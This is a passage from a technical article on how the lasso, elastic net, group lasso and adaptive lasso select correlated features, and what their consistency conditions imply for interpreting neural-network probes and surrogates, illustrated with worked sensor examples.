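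y* = (y followed by p zeros).

Dividing by √(1 + λ2) restores the columns to their original length of 1. One fits a lasso to X* and y* with penalty λ1/√(1 + λ2), then divides the coefficients by √(1 + λ2). (Zou and Hastie leave out the ½ in front of the error, so their λ1 is twice the one in Example A, but their λ2 is the same.) The enlarged data set has n + p observations, so the elastic net can select all p features.

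The invented observations show what goes wrong in Example A. With 100 real observations and λ2 = 0.5, they have the same effect as adding 50 observations with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and 50 with x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, all with an output of 0. The network does output 0 when x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, but it outputs 1 when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, so half of the invented observations are false.

#### Rescaling by 1 + λ2

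Zou and Hastie call the solution described so far the "naive" elastic net, because it shrinks the coefficients twice, once through each part of the penalty. They correct this by multiplying the coefficients by 1 + λ2, which leaves the support unchanged. In Example A, this changes the coefficients from (0.40, 0.31) to (0.60, 0.47).

They proved that the rescaled elastic net is the same as a lasso in which every correlation between features is divided by 1 + λ2 and each feature's covariance with the target is unchanged. In Example A, the calculation therefore uses a correlation of 0.63 between the sensors instead of 0.95. With a correlation of 0.63, x1 alone couldn't account for x2's covariance of 0.95 with the output, so x2 gets a coefficient of its own. As λ2 grows, the correlation used in the calculation approaches zero, so the method comes closer to setting each feature's coefficient separately,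 and the solution for Example A approaches (0.90, 0.85).

*Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2010) introduced the widely used glmnet package, which minimises the naive objective without rescaling. The package sets the two penalties through an overall strength λ and a mixing weight α, where λ1 = αλ and λ2 = (1 − α)λ. The settings in Example A correspond to λ = 0.6 and α = 1/6.

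#### The grouping effect and its bound

Zou and Hastie call the tendency to give correlated features similar coefficients the grouping effect. They proved a bound on how far apart the naive coefficients of features i and j can be:

|bi − bj| / |y|₁ ≤ √(2(1 − ρ)) / λ2.

Here ρ is the sample correlation between the two features, |y|₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the target, and each feature's column has length 1. The theorem assumes that bi and bj are both non-zero and have the same sign.

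The proof is short. Subtracting one feature's optimality condition from the other's cancels the λ1 terms and leaves

λ2·(bi − bj) = (xi − xj)·r,

where r is the residual. The length of xi − xj is √(2(1 − ρ)). The length of r is at most the length of y, since otherwise setting every coefficient to zero would be a better solution. Multiplying the two lengths gives the bound.

The same-sign condition makes the λ1 terms cancel. If the signs differ, or one coefficient is zero, those terms can only narrow the gap, so the bound still holds, and Breheny states it without the condition. The bound applies to negatively correlated features after flipping the sign of one of them. The proof also works with the Euclidean length of y in place of |y|₁, and this gives a tighter bound because the Euclidean length is never larger. *Exploiting Covariate Similarity in Sparse Regression via the Pairwise Elastic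 Net* (Lorbert, Eis and colleagues, 2010) quotes the bound in that form.

In Example A, the tighter version limits the gap to at most 0.63, but the actual gap is 0.09, so the bound is quite loose. It still shows where the grouping comes from, because the right-hand side depends on the strength of the penalty and the correlation between the features, but not on how either feature relates to the target. *When are novel methods for analyzing complex chemical mixtures in epidemiology beneficial?* makes the same point about studies of pollutants: the elastic net's groups reflect which exposures occur together, not which ones are associated with the disease. Nearly equal coefficients are therefore weak evidence that the network treats the two features alike.

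### The group lasso

With the group lasso, the researcher divides the features into groups before fitting. The penalty is

λ × the sum over groups of √pg·‖bg‖,

where pg is the number of features in group g and ‖bg‖ is the length of the group's coefficient vector. If every group has one feature, this is the lasso. For a single group of two features, points with the same penalty form circles, so nothing encourages one of the two coefficients to be zero. The penalty does have a sharp point where the whole group is zero, and *sparsegl* (2022), a paper on software for these penalties, explains that this is why entire groups drop out.

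Let cg be the list of covariances between the group's features and the residual. The conditions are

cg = λ·√pg·bg/‖bg‖ if the group is in,
‖cg‖ ≤ λ·√pg if the group is out.

The factor √pg stops large groups from being selected just because they are large. Suppose no feature is related to the target, but each has a covariance of 0.1 with it by chance. The length of cg is then 0.2 for a group of four and 1.0 for a group of 100. Without the factor, the group of 100 would pass a threshold five times as high as the group of four could.

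Both sensors of Example A are now in one group, and λ = 0.2. When both coefficients are zero, the covariances are 1 and 0.95, and the vector they form has length 1.38. This exceeds the threshold of 0.2 × √2 = 0.28, so the group enters the model. Solving the first condition numerically gives coefficients of about (0.44, 0.35).

Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *A note on the group lasso and a sparse group lasso*, point out that the coefficients of a selected group solve a ridge regression whose penalty depends on the length of the coefficient vector. This is why the group lasso's answer is close to the elastic net's. In Example A, the penalty is 0.28/0.57, or about 0.5, which happens to match the λ2 of the elastic net example. The gap between the coefficients is again 0.09. Both coefficients are non-zero when λ is below about 0.98 and zero when it is above, so no value of λ selects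 x1 alone.

Preparing the data differently can reverse this result. Yuan and Lin (2006), who developed the group lasso in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, assume that the features in each group have first been replaced by uncorrelated combinations of themselves. Friedman and colleagues note that this changes the problem. The penalty now applies to the size of the group's combined prediction instead of the size of its coefficients, so it no longer favours splitting the weight. In Example A, converting the solution back to the original sensors gives (0.72, 0), which is the least-squares answer shrunk by 28%. With noisy data, however, this version also divides weight between the two sensors as unstably as least squares does. If a paper reports a "group lasso" without saying how it scaled the groups, readers can't tell which version it used.

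### Where the groups come from

Yuan and Lin had in mind cases where the groups are obvious. If a regression represents a person's blood type with several yes/no variables, it makes sense to include all of them or none. Huang and Zhang (2009) proved in *The Benefit of Group Sparsity* that the group lasso does better than the lasso when the relevant features fill a small number of the groups. Their theory also predicts weaknesses of the group lasso, which their simulations confirmed.

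Neurons don't come with obvious groups. A researcher could group them by layer or by correlation, but would be choosing the groups before seeing how the features relate to the target. Lorbert and colleagues describe the need for precise groups as a limitation, along with the rule that each feature belongs to only one. In Example A, the group lasso includes x2 if the sensors are in the same group, but if they are in separate groups it is equivalent to the lasso and excludes x2.

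The sparse group lasso, which Friedman and colleagues proposed, tries to select features within groups as well. It combines the two penalties:

λG × the sum over groups of ‖bg‖ + λ1 × the sum of all |bj|.

(They leave out the √pg factor for simplicity.) A group is left out if, after each of its covariances is moved towards zero by λ1, stopping at zero, the resulting vector has Euclidean length at most λG. Within a selected group, a feature's coefficient is zero if its covariance with the residual is at most λ1, as in the lasso.

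With λG = λ1 = 0.1, the solution for Example A is about (0.53, 0.30), so the unused sensor is still selected. Removing it requires λ1 to be at least 19 times λG. If b2 is zero, the residual is (λ1 + λG)·x1, and its covariance with x2 is 0.95·(λ1 + λG). For b2 to be zero, this covariance must be no more than λ1, so λ1 must be at least 95% of λ1 + λG. If the sensors had a correlation of 0.99, λ1 would have to be at least 99% of the total.

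Friedman and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 100 features in ten blocks, some of which contained both relevant and irrelevant features. They judged it an effective compromise between the lasso and the group lasso. But the correlation within blocks was only 0.2, so the simulation provides little evidence about how the method handles near-duplicates like the sensors.

The table gives the solutions for Example A, where the correct coefficients are (1, 0).

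| Method | Settings | b1 | b2 | Variance of output explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | – | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |
| Lasso | λ1 = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0 | 99% |
| Elastic net, naive | λ1 = 0.1, λ2 = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 90% |
| Elastic net, rescaled | λ1 = 0.1, λ2 = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 98% |
| Elastic net, rescaled | λ1 = 0.1, λ2 very large | 0.90 | 0.85 | 43% |
| Group lasso, original sensors | λ = 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 94% |
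| Group lasso, uncorrelated combinations | λ = 0.2 | 0.72 | 0 | 92% |
| Sparse group lasso | λG = 0.1, λ1 = 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 96% |

In their usual forms, the elastic net and the group lasso both give substantial weight to a sensor that the network never uses. We would not detect this from accuracy, because the rescaled elastic net explains almost as much of the output as the lasso does, even with 44% of its weight on the unused sensor.

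### What noise does to the lasso's choice

The lasso has looked clearly best so far only because the data were perfect. Suppose instead that we have 100 observations of the output of the network in Example A, with added noise of standard deviation 3.

When λ1 is very large, every coefficient is zero. As we lower it, the first feature to enter is the one with the largest covariance with the target, because that is the first to break the condition for staying out. On average, the covariances are 1 for x1 and 0.95 for x2. The difference between them is only 0.05, and in a sample of 100 it has a standard error of

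3 × √0.10 / √100 = 0.095,

where 0.10 is the variance of x1 − x2. By a normal approximation, the difference is negative in about 30% of samples. In those samples, the lasso selects the unused sensor first.

Weakening the penalty often does not correct the mistake. By the same approximation, at λ1 = 0.5 the lasso selects x1 alone in about 58% of samples and x2 alone in about 20%. In most of the rest, it selects both. Reducing the chance of a wrong first choice to 5% would take roughly 1,000 observations.

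People usually mean this weakness when they call the lasso arbitrary. Zou and Hastie say that it tends to select one feature from a highly correlated group without regard to which. Lorbert and colleagues add that there is no qualitative reason to prefer one member of such a group, which is too strong a claim if the aim is to find the features a model uses. In Example A, x1 is the right choice because it is the only sensor the network uses. The lasso selects x1 when the data are exact, but the evidence for it is a small difference in covariance, which a modest amount of noise can hide.

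The other penalties don't recover that evidence. They all treat the two sensors symmetrically, so the sensor with the larger sample covariance with the target can't get the smaller coefficient. In the 30% of samples where the lasso selects x2 first, both the elastic net and the group lasso fitted to the original sensors also give x2 the larger coefficient whenever the two coefficients differ.

The elastic net is much more stable. With λ2 = 0.5 and both sensors in the model, the gap between its naive coefficients has a standard deviation of about 0.17 across samples, compared with 1.9 for least squares. A researcher who repeated the analysis would get similar coefficients each time and would usually select both sensors. The penalty causes this stability by pulling the coefficients together in every sample, so the stability isn't evidence that the network uses both sensors.

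### What each penalty assumes about correlated features

We can read a penalty as an expectation about the coefficients before seeing the data. In the glmnet paper, Friedman and colleagues call the squared penalty ideal when there are many features and all have non-zero coefficients. The lasso penalty corresponds to expecting a few large coefficients and many close to zero. The elastic net lies between the two. The group lasso adds the expectation that a group's features are relevant or irrelevant together.

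These expectations are often sensible for prediction. If several features are noisy measurements of the same hidden quantity, and the label depends on that quantity, averaging them cancels some of the noise. A method that shares weight among them should therefore predict better than one that picks a single measurement. Zou and Hastie simulated a case like this, with three hidden quantities, five near-copies of each, and 25 irrelevant features. All 15 near-copies had the same true coefficient, which favors sharing weight. The elastic net had a median prediction error of 34.5 and selected a median of 16 features, while the lasso had a median error of 46.6 and selected a median of 11.

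Breheny varied this assumption. In one set of simulations, the five relevant features formed their own correlated block. In another, all 100 features were equally correlated, so correlation didn't help identify the relevant ones. The elastic net beat the lasso in both cases when the correlation was high, but by much more in the first.

Sharing can also help on real data. Zou and Hastie predicted a marker of prostate cancer from eight clinical measurements, using 67 patients to fit the models and 30 to test them. The elastic net's test error was 0.381 (standard error 0.105) and the lasso's was 0.499 (standard error 0.161), so the test set was too small to show which was better. Cross-validation chose λ2 = 1,000, so large that the elastic net practically ignored the correlations between measurements. Each method selected five measurements, and four were the same. The lasso's fifth was the amount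 of benign prostate enlargement, while the elastic net's was how far the cancer had penetrated the capsule around the prostate. This difference is important to someone who wants to know which measurements matter, even if either model would do for prediction.

Breheny gives a genetic example where the assumption of shared effects fails. People may nearly always inherit two neighbouring gene variants together, yet one may be harmless and the other very harmful. Breheny considers splitting the estimated effect between them a reasonable compromise, since it is often hard to tell which one is responsible. That seems right for predicting who will become ill, but the split coefficients don't show which variant causes the harm, which someone deciding which one to edit would need to know.

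Example A has the same structure. The rescaled elastic net predicts the network's output well as long as the two sensors' readings rise and fall together. But if we set x1 to 1 and x2 to 0, it predicts 0.60 and the network outputs 1. If we set x1 to 0 and x2 to 1, it predicts 0.47 and the network outputs 0.

Some networks do share weight between correlated inputs. Developers often train networks with weight decay, a squared penalty on the weights, which in a linear network would spread weight over two similar inputs as ridge regression does. An elastic net fitted to that network's output would correctly include both inputs. But it would also include both for the network in Example A, so we can't tell from its selection which kind of network we have.

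## When the selected set is provably correct, and correct about what

Statisticians have worked out fairly exactly when the lasso selects the true support, which is the set of features with non-zero coefficients in the linear model that generated the label. Their standard is selection consistency, which means that the probability of selecting exactly this set tends to one as the number of observations grows. The main requirement is that the features in this set do not predict any irrelevant feature too well.

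Zhao and Yu (2006) named this the irrepresentable condition in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006) had reached a similar condition in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, where they used the lasso to find which variables in a large set depend directly on one another. Zou (2006) independently derived a closely related necessary condition in *The adaptive lasso and its oracle properties*.

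### Deriving the irrepresentable condition

Write S for the true support, β for the true coefficients of the features in S, and b for the coefficients that the lasso gives them. Three more symbols describe the features, which are standardised:

- R_SS is the correlation matrix of the features in S.
- R_jS is the list of correlations between an irrelevant feature j and the features in S.
- s is the list of signs (+1 or −1) of the true coefficients.

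Ignore noise for now, and suppose the lasso has selected exactly the features in S, with the right signs. The residual is then the sum of (βk − bk)·xk over those features. By the optimality conditions from the previous section, each selected feature has a covariance with the residual of λ1 times its sign, so

R_SS·(β − b) = λ1·s, and therefore β − b = λ1·R_SS⁻¹·s.

This is how far the penalty shrinks the coefficients. An irrelevant feature j stays out only if its own covariance with the residual is at most λ1 in size. That covariance is R_jS·(β − b), or λ1·R_jS·R_SS⁻¹·s. Dividing by λ1 leaves

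|R_jS·R_SS⁻¹·s| ≤ 1.

The penalty strength has cancelled out, so if this fails, changing λ1 will not help.

The product R_jS·R_SS⁻¹ lists the coefficients from a regression of an irrelevant feature j on the relevant features S. To check the condition for j, we reverse the sign of any coefficient whose feature has a negative effect on the label, then add up the coefficients. The total must lie between −1 and 1.

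Zhao and Yu proved that, for a fixed number of features, the lasso finds the true support and the right signs with probability tending to one if every irrelevant feature's total is below 1 in size by some margin and the penalty is suitable. If any total reaches 1 in size, that probability does not tend to one, even if someone who knew the answer chose the best penalty for each sample.

Example A passes because regressing x2 on x1 gives a coefficient of 0.95, which is below 1. Any problem with two features, only one of them relevant, passes because the total is their correlation.

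### Example B, where the lasso selects an unused feature

In Example B, the network outputs x1 + x2 and ignores x3, which is (2/3)·x1 + (2/3)·x2 + (1/3)·e. Regressing x3 on x1 and x2 gives each a coefficient of 2/3. The true coefficients of x1 and x2 in the output are both positive, so the two regression coefficients add up to 4/3 and the condition fails.

With exact data and a lasso penalty of strength λ, the solution for λ up to 1/3 is

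b = (1 − 3λ, 1 − 3λ, 3λ).

Between 1/3 and 4/3, only x3 remains, with a coefficient of 4/3 − λ. Above 4/3, every coefficient is zero.

| λ | b1 | b2 | b3 | Variance of output explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 98.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 94% |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 76% |

A researcher who wants a one-feature probe of this network therefore gets the only feature the network doesn't use. With a weaker penalty, the probe includes all three features. No λ above zero selects only x1 and x2.

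The lasso does this because x3 can partly replace x1 and x2 with a smaller total penalty. Giving x3 a coefficient of t allows b1 and b2 to fall by 2t/3 each, so the sum of the coefficients falls by t/3 and the penalty falls by λt/3. However, the prediction now contains t·e/3, which raises half the mean squared error by t²/18. When t is small, t² is much smaller than t, so adding a small enough amount of x3 always lowers the penalty by more than it raises the error. The best value is t = 3λ.

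Noise in the output doesn't solve the lasso's problem either. In a finite sample, the noise happens to correlate slightly with e. A negative correlation can cancel the advantage of x3, so that some λ gives the right set, but if the correlation is positive, no λ does. Zhao and Yu's proof implies that the lasso can find the right set in only about half of samples, however large the samples are.

Changing one sign in the network fixes the problem. If the network computed x1 − x2, the total would be 2/3 − 2/3 = 0 and the condition would hold comfortably. Zhao and Yu tested both versions with these three features, 1,000 observations and noise of variance 1. With true coefficients of 2 and 3, the lasso selected x3 first and never dropped it, but with −2 and 3, a suitable penalty gave the right set. Both versions have the same correlation matrix, so the matrix alone is not enough to predict whether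 the lasso will work.

The usual warning signs, high correlation and high VIF, are unreliable here. Example A has higher values of both than Example B, yet A passes and B fails.

### How often the condition holds

To see how demanding the condition is, Zhao and Yu drew 1,000 random correlation matrices for each of several problem sizes and assumed that all relevant features had positive coefficients. The table gives the share of matrices that met the condition.

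| Candidate features | 1/8 relevant | 1/4 relevant | 1/2 relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 73% | 34% |
| 32 | 83% | 22% | 1.3% |
| 128 | 43% | under 1% | 0% |
| 256 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

These matrices are like the ones a researcher would get by measuring p independent features on only p observations. With 256 features, a typical correlation is therefore about 0.06. When many features are relevant, these small correlations can add up to more than 1.

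If q features are relevant, the condition holds when every pairwise correlation is below 1/(2q − 1) by a fixed proportion. For five relevant neurons the limit is 0.11. For sets as large as the 45 to 62 neurons that Blicharz and Grunwald's probes selected in BERT, it is about 0.01, and real activations are very unlikely to stay below that. The condition can also hold when correlations are well above the limit, as it does whenever all features share the same positive correlation.

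In another simulation, Zhao and Yu tested how well the condition predicts whether the lasso finds the right set in finite samples. They used 100 observations with little noise and 32 features, five of them relevant. Of 100 random designs, 33 met the condition. The lasso nearly always found the right set when the largest total was below 0.8, and almost never when it was above 1.3.

### Signal strength and sample size

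When there is noise, correct selection requires a suitable penalty as well as the condition. The penalty has to be strong enough to keep out irrelevant features that correlate with the noise by chance. With n samples, p features and normal noise of standard deviation σ, the largest such chance covariance is around σ·√(2·log p / n). The penalty also has to be weak enough not to shrink a relevant coefficient to zero. Both are possible only if the smallest relevant coefficient is large compared with σ·√(log p / n), which is called the minimum-signal requirement.

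The requirement gets harder to meet as the irrepresentable total approaches 1, because the gap between the total and 1 limits how much noise the lasso can tolerate. In Example A that gap is 0.05. Suppose we add noise of standard deviation 3 to the output and set λ1 to 0.5. By a normal approximation, the lasso needs about 3,800 observations to select x1 alone in 95% of samples. If the correlation between the sensors were 0.5, the lasso would need about 290.

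The guarantees allow many more candidates than samples. With normal noise, Zhao and Yu's result lets the number of candidates grow almost exponentially with a power of n, provided that the number of relevant features grows slowly and their coefficients don't shrink too fast. With heavier-tailed noise, it allows only slower growth. Jia and Yu (2010), in *On Model Selection Consistency of the Elastic Net When p ≫ n*, require n to grow faster than q·log(p − q). For 50 relevant neurons (q) among BERT's 9,984 (p), that expression is about 460. This is a growth rate, not a required sample size, so 460 sentences, or even 4,600, may not be enough.

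### The elastic net can break a correct selection

Adding the squared penalty changes how much the coefficients shrink, and the same derivation then gives a different condition:

|R_jS·(R_SS + λ2·I)⁻¹·(λ1·s + λ2·β)| ≤ λ1,

where I is the identity matrix. Zhu, Adjakossa and colleagues (2021), in *Sign Consistency of the Generalized Elastic Net Estimator*, set out an equivalent version beside the lasso's condition. They credit Yuan and Lin with proving that it is sufficient when the number of features is fixed, and Jia and Yu extended the result to more features than observations. Unlike the lasso's condition, it depends on the sizes of the true coefficients and not only on their signs.

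In Example A, with λ1 = 0.1 and λ2 = 0.5, the left side is

0.95 × (0.1 + 0.5) / 1.5 = 0.38,

against a limit of 0.10. With λ2 = 0 it is 0.095, just inside the limit. This is why the lasso selected only the right sensor in the previous section and the elastic net added the unused one. Collecting more readings at these settings would only make the mistake more reliable.

The theorem requires only that some pair of penalties meet the condition, so the elastic net can still select features consistently in Example A. But λ2 must then be so small that the elastic net loses almost all of the grouping effect people choose it for.

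In Example B, no pair of elastic-net penalties selects only x1 and x2. Excluding x3 would require λ1 to be above 4/3, where the coefficients of x1 and x2 are already zero. Jia and Yu found more generally that when the lasso can't select the true model, the elastic net very probably can't either.

There are exceptions where the elastic net meets its condition but the lasso does not. Suppose three independent features have true coefficients of 1, 1 and 12, and an irrelevant feature has correlations of 0.6, 0.6 and −0.1 with them. These correlations sum to 1.1, above the lasso's limit of 1, so the lasso fails. The elastic net meets its condition once λ2 is at least 0.1, because the large third coefficient happens to offset the other two. If the third coefficient were 1, the elastic net would fail too.

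Zhu and colleagues try to remove the correlations instead. They rewrite the regression in terms of uncorrelated combinations of the features, but keep the lasso penalty on the original coefficients. In their simulations, relevant features had correlations of 0.3 with each other and 0.5 with the irrelevant ones. The lasso and elastic-net conditions failed, while the condition for the new method held. The method also selected fewer irrelevant features than the elastic net. It needs the features' covariance matrix, but for a neural network that can be estimated from unlabelled text.

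### The group lasso is correct about groups

Bach (2007), in *Consistency of the Group Lasso and Multiple Kernel Learning*, derived the corresponding condition for a fixed set of groups. A group has no single sign, so its place in the formula goes to its direction, the group's true coefficients divided by their length. For every irrelevant group g, the condition is

‖R_gS·R_SS⁻¹·u‖ < √pg.

Here S contains every feature in the relevant groups, and u lists each relevant group's direction multiplied by the square root of the number of features in the group. When every group has one feature, this is the lasso's condition. Bach proved that the strict inequality is sufficient for correct selection and that the version with ≤ is necessary. When the two sides are equal, selection can succeed or fail.

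The result for Example B depends on the grouping. If x1 and x2 form one group and x3 is alone, the left side is again 4/3, which exceeds the limit of 1, so the group lasso fails. Without the square-root factors, the left side is 0.94 and the group lasso succeeds. But someone who already knew to group x1 and x2 would have little need for the group lasso, and clustering wouldn't put them together because they are uncorrelated.

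If x1 and x3 form one group and x2 forms its own, both groups contain a used feature. There is no irrelevant group to exclude, so the condition holds automatically. The group lasso is provably consistent, and it selects all three features. The same happens in Example A when both sensors share a group. The theorem guarantees that each selected group contains at least one relevant feature, but not that every feature in the group is relevant.

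### How the adaptive lasso weakens the requirement

The lasso fails in Example B because it shrinks the relevant coefficients, which leaves variation in the response that x3 can fit. Zou's adaptive lasso reduces that shrinkage by giving each feature its own penalty. It first estimates each coefficient, for example by least squares, then penalises feature j by λ·|bj| divided by the absolute value of that estimate, or by a power of that absolute value. Features with large initial estimates therefore get small penalties.

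Zou proved that the adaptive lasso gives selection consistency whatever the correlations, provided the number of features is fixed and there is no exact linear dependence among them. As data accumulate, the initial coefficients of irrelevant features approach zero, so their penalties grow without limit relative to those on the relevant features. The estimates for the relevant features also become as accurate as if the true support were known in advance, which is called the oracle property.

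Least squares can't provide the initial estimate when there are more features than observations, so it usually comes from a lasso. Van de Geer, Bühlmann and Zhou (2010) show in *The adaptive and the thresholded Lasso for potentially misspecified models* that the adaptive lasso still essentially needs a weighted irrepresentable condition, which they call quite restrictive. This condition multiplies each relevant feature's contribution to the total by that feature's penalty weight, then divides the total by the irrelevant feature's weight.

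In Example B, a first-stage lasso with λ = 0.1 gives coefficients of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.30. The weighted total is

(4/3) × 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.57,

so the second stage can remove x3. A first stage with λ = 0.2 gives 0.40, 0.40 and 0.60, and the total is 2.0. The method works only if the first-stage λ is below 1/7. Above 1/3, the first stage drops x1 and x2, and the second stage can't bring them back.

*Adaptive Lasso for High Dimensional Regression and Gaussian Graphical Modeling* (2009) is more optimistic, and proves that the method can find the true support under fairly general conditions with many more features than observations. (Randomising the penalties is another remedy, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proved can succeed where the plain lasso's condition fails.)

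The oracle property is also easy to overinterpret, because it describes what happens as the sample grows while the true coefficients stay fixed. *On the Distribution of the Adaptive LASSO Estimator* warns that such results can be misleading about how an estimator behaves, especially when it selects a model. In a real sample, some relevant coefficients may be about as small as the noise, and the adaptive lasso can easily drop them.

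Some researchers aim for less than recovering the exact support. Van de Geer and colleagues try to detect the larger coefficients while keeping the number of false selections at most proportional to the number of relevant features. Bühlmann, Rütimann and colleagues (2012), in *Correlated variables in regression*, give priority to not missing relevant features, so they cluster the features and select whole clusters, accepting more false selections. Either aim is reasonable for drawing up a list of candidates to test, but we still wouldn't know which candidates are relevant.

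### Probes with labels from outside the network

All these theorems are about the linear model that generated the label. In the wear example from the first section, only one of the two features, x2, generates the label, so the irrepresentable condition holds. With λ1 = 0.5 and 420 readings, the lasso selects x2 alone in about 95% of samples, and that share tends to 100% as the number of readings grows.

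So the selection is provably correct about wear, but the network uses only x1. If anything, more data makes the wrong conclusion about the network look better supported. A surrogate avoids this problem, but the remaining problems affect both surrogates and probes.

### Dense and non-linear relations

The theorems assume that most true coefficients are exactly zero. In a network, thousands of neurons may each have a small effect. The true support would then include nearly every neuron, so a short list couldn't match it.

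Van de Geer and colleagues instead compare the lasso with a different target, the best sparse approximation, which balances accuracy against the number of features. That balance depends on the noise level, so the target changes as the sample grows. Suppose 1,000 uncorrelated features have true coefficients of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, with noise of variance 1. Using the constants in the paper and a guarantee of about 90%, the target contains two features at 10,000 observations and 21 at a million. More data helps by revealing weaker effects, but the list of features keeps getting longer.

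Zhang and Huang (2008), in *The Sparsity and Bias of the Lasso Selection in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, also allow small non-zero coefficients outside an ideal model. Under a condition on the features' correlations, they prove that the lasso selects a model of roughly the right size, although such a model can still contain the wrong features.

Van de Geer and colleagues and Bach both allow the true relation to be non-linear, but their results then concern its best linear approximation, whose support may contain none of the features the model uses. The network from the first section outputs the square of x1, and its best linear surrogate gives x1 a coefficient of zero. Suppose one neuron holds x1 and a second, which the network ignores, holds the absolute value of x1. The second neuron explains 88% of the output's variance. With enough data, a lasso selects only the second neuron,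 which is the correct support for the best linear approximation.

More observations of the same kind would not change this result, but different ones might, because the best linear approximation depends on which inputs the researcher uses. If every x1 in the data were positive, the two neurons would be identical and the regression couldn't separate them.

### Missing features

When a relevant feature is absent from the candidates, the regression gives its role to whatever correlates with it. Suppose the researcher in Example B never records x1. The best linear model of the network's output is then

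0.2·x2 + 1.2·x3,

which explains 90% of the variance. The unused x3 has six times the coefficient of x2. Both features belong to the support of this model, so there is nothing for the lasso to exclude, and with enough data and a weak enough penalty it will correctly select both.

More rows of data would not help, because the fit is already the best possible with these columns. The researcher would have to add the missing column. The unexplained 10% might mean that a column is missing, but noise or non-linearity could also produce it.

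### Checking a condition that depends on the answer

Checking the irrepresentable condition requires knowing the true support and the signs of its coefficients, which the lasso is supposed to find.

A wrong set can satisfy the condition when the selected set is used in place of the true one. In Example B, a lasso with λ = 0.5 selects x3 alone. If x3 were the true support, the totals for x1 and x2 would be their correlations with x3, which are 0.67. Both are below 1, so the wrong set satisfies the condition. Requiring the condition to hold for every possible support of a given size and every combination of signs avoids this circularity, but it is much too strict for most real activations.

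More data improves the estimates of the correlations but does not remove the circularity. Zhao and Yu point out, as does Bach, that with a great deal of data one can avoid it by running ordinary least squares and dropping every feature whose coefficient is below a suitable threshold in magnitude. This method is selection consistent without the irrepresentable condition, as long as no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. In Zhao and Yu's simulations, the lasso did no better than this method in large samples, although it seemed to have an advantage in small ones.

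Researchers can often use this method with a surrogate, because they can query the network as many times as they need. They can't use it with a probe that has more neurons than labelled sentences, or with one that includes all the neurons of a BERT layer, because those neurons are exactly dependent.

### Penalties tuned for prediction

The consistency theorems also assume a penalty chosen for selection. Researchers more often use cross-validation to choose the penalty, λ, that best predicts held-out data. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that the ideal penalty for prediction does not consistently select the true model, and Zou adds that the resulting model includes many noise features.

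The conflict between prediction and selection exists even when the features are uncorrelated. With 10 relevant features that have large coefficients and 1,000 irrelevant ones, a stronger penalty keeps out more irrelevant features but also shrinks the relevant coefficients further from their true values, which harms prediction. Prediction is best at a λ of about 1.95·σ/√n. Each irrelevant feature's chance covariance with the noise has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so about 5% of these covariances exceed this λ in absolute value. The lasso then selects all 10 relevant features and about 50 irrelevant ones.

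Collecting more data doesn't shorten that list. The chance covariances shrink in proportion to 1/√n, but the best λ for prediction shrinks at the same rate, so about 50 irrelevant features are selected whether there are ten thousand observations or ten million. Consistent selection requires a λ that falls towards zero more slowly than 1/√n, which makes predictions somewhat worse. Van de Geer and colleagues consider cross-validation the most appropriate way to choose the penalties for their two methods, but their theorems don't cover penalties chosen that way.

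## Selecting inputs while the network is being trained

A probe or surrogate can only describe an existing network. Someone who trains the network can instead select inputs during training, by penalising the first-layer weights until all the weights from some inputs are zero. The trained weights then show which inputs the network cannot be using, however strongly the inputs are correlated.

### What a zero group proves

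Each node in the first hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs. If the layer has 20 nodes, each input has 20 weights, which we can treat as one group. If every weight in the group for x2 is exactly zero, changing x2 changes none of the sums, and therefore nothing later in the network, so the network does not use x2. This follows from the weights alone, so it holds even for combinations of inputs that never occur in the data, and no experiment is needed to confirm it.

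The argument holds only if x2 cannot affect the network's output by any other path. A skip connection, which carries inputs past a layer, would be another path. So would a normalisation step that divides each observation's inputs by their standard deviation, because changing x2 would then rescale all the other inputs.

A non-zero group proves much less. *Deep Transformation Model* (2024) follows a common convention in calling inputs with non-zero first-layer weights important, but those weights show only that an input is connected to a hidden node. That node's outgoing weights may all be zero. The input may also feed two identical nodes whose outgoing weights are +1 and −1, so their effects cancel.

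An input can be very influential even if its group of first-layer weights is tiny. In a linear network, for example, dividing all the first-layer weights by 1,000 and multiplying the next layer's by 1,000 leaves the output unchanged. Ordinary gradient descent tends to produce tiny groups instead of exact zeros. Proximal gradient descent produces exact zeros by reducing the length of every group by a set amount after each step and setting any group shorter than that amount to zero.

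### The group lasso on first-layer weights

The simplest method adds a group-lasso penalty to the training error, with each input's weights forming one group. A plain lasso on individual weights works less well because an input drops out only when all its weights are zero. Since each group covers only one input, the penalty no longer favours sharing weight between two similar sensors.

In a linear network, this method turns out to be the ordinary lasso. Let uj be the list of weights leaving input j, and w the list of weights from the hidden nodes to the output. The input's overall coefficient is bj = w·uj, and the shortest uj that achieves it has length |bj|/‖w‖. For a given w, the group penalty is therefore proportional to the sum of the |bj|. (Something must also limit w, or training could escape the penalty by the rescaling described above.)

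The lasso's failure in Example B therefore also occurs when inputs are selected during training. Suppose we train a linear network on the target x1 + x2, with a penalty equivalent to λ = 0.1. The trained network has coefficients of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.30, so it uses x3, although the target does not depend on x3. A surrogate with those coefficients would misdescribe the network it was fitted to, but here they are the trained network's own coefficients.

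As before, this happens because an equal penalty on every input also shrinks the weights of the relevant ones. Simulations suggest that the group lasso also selects badly with non-linear networks, but Dinh and Ho, who have studied the question most closely, have not proved it.

### Dinh and Ho's two-stage method

Dinh and Ho (2020), in *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso*, adapted Zou's remedy to networks. They first train with the group lasso, then train again with the penalty

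ζ × the sum over inputs of ‖uj‖ / ‖ûj‖^γ,

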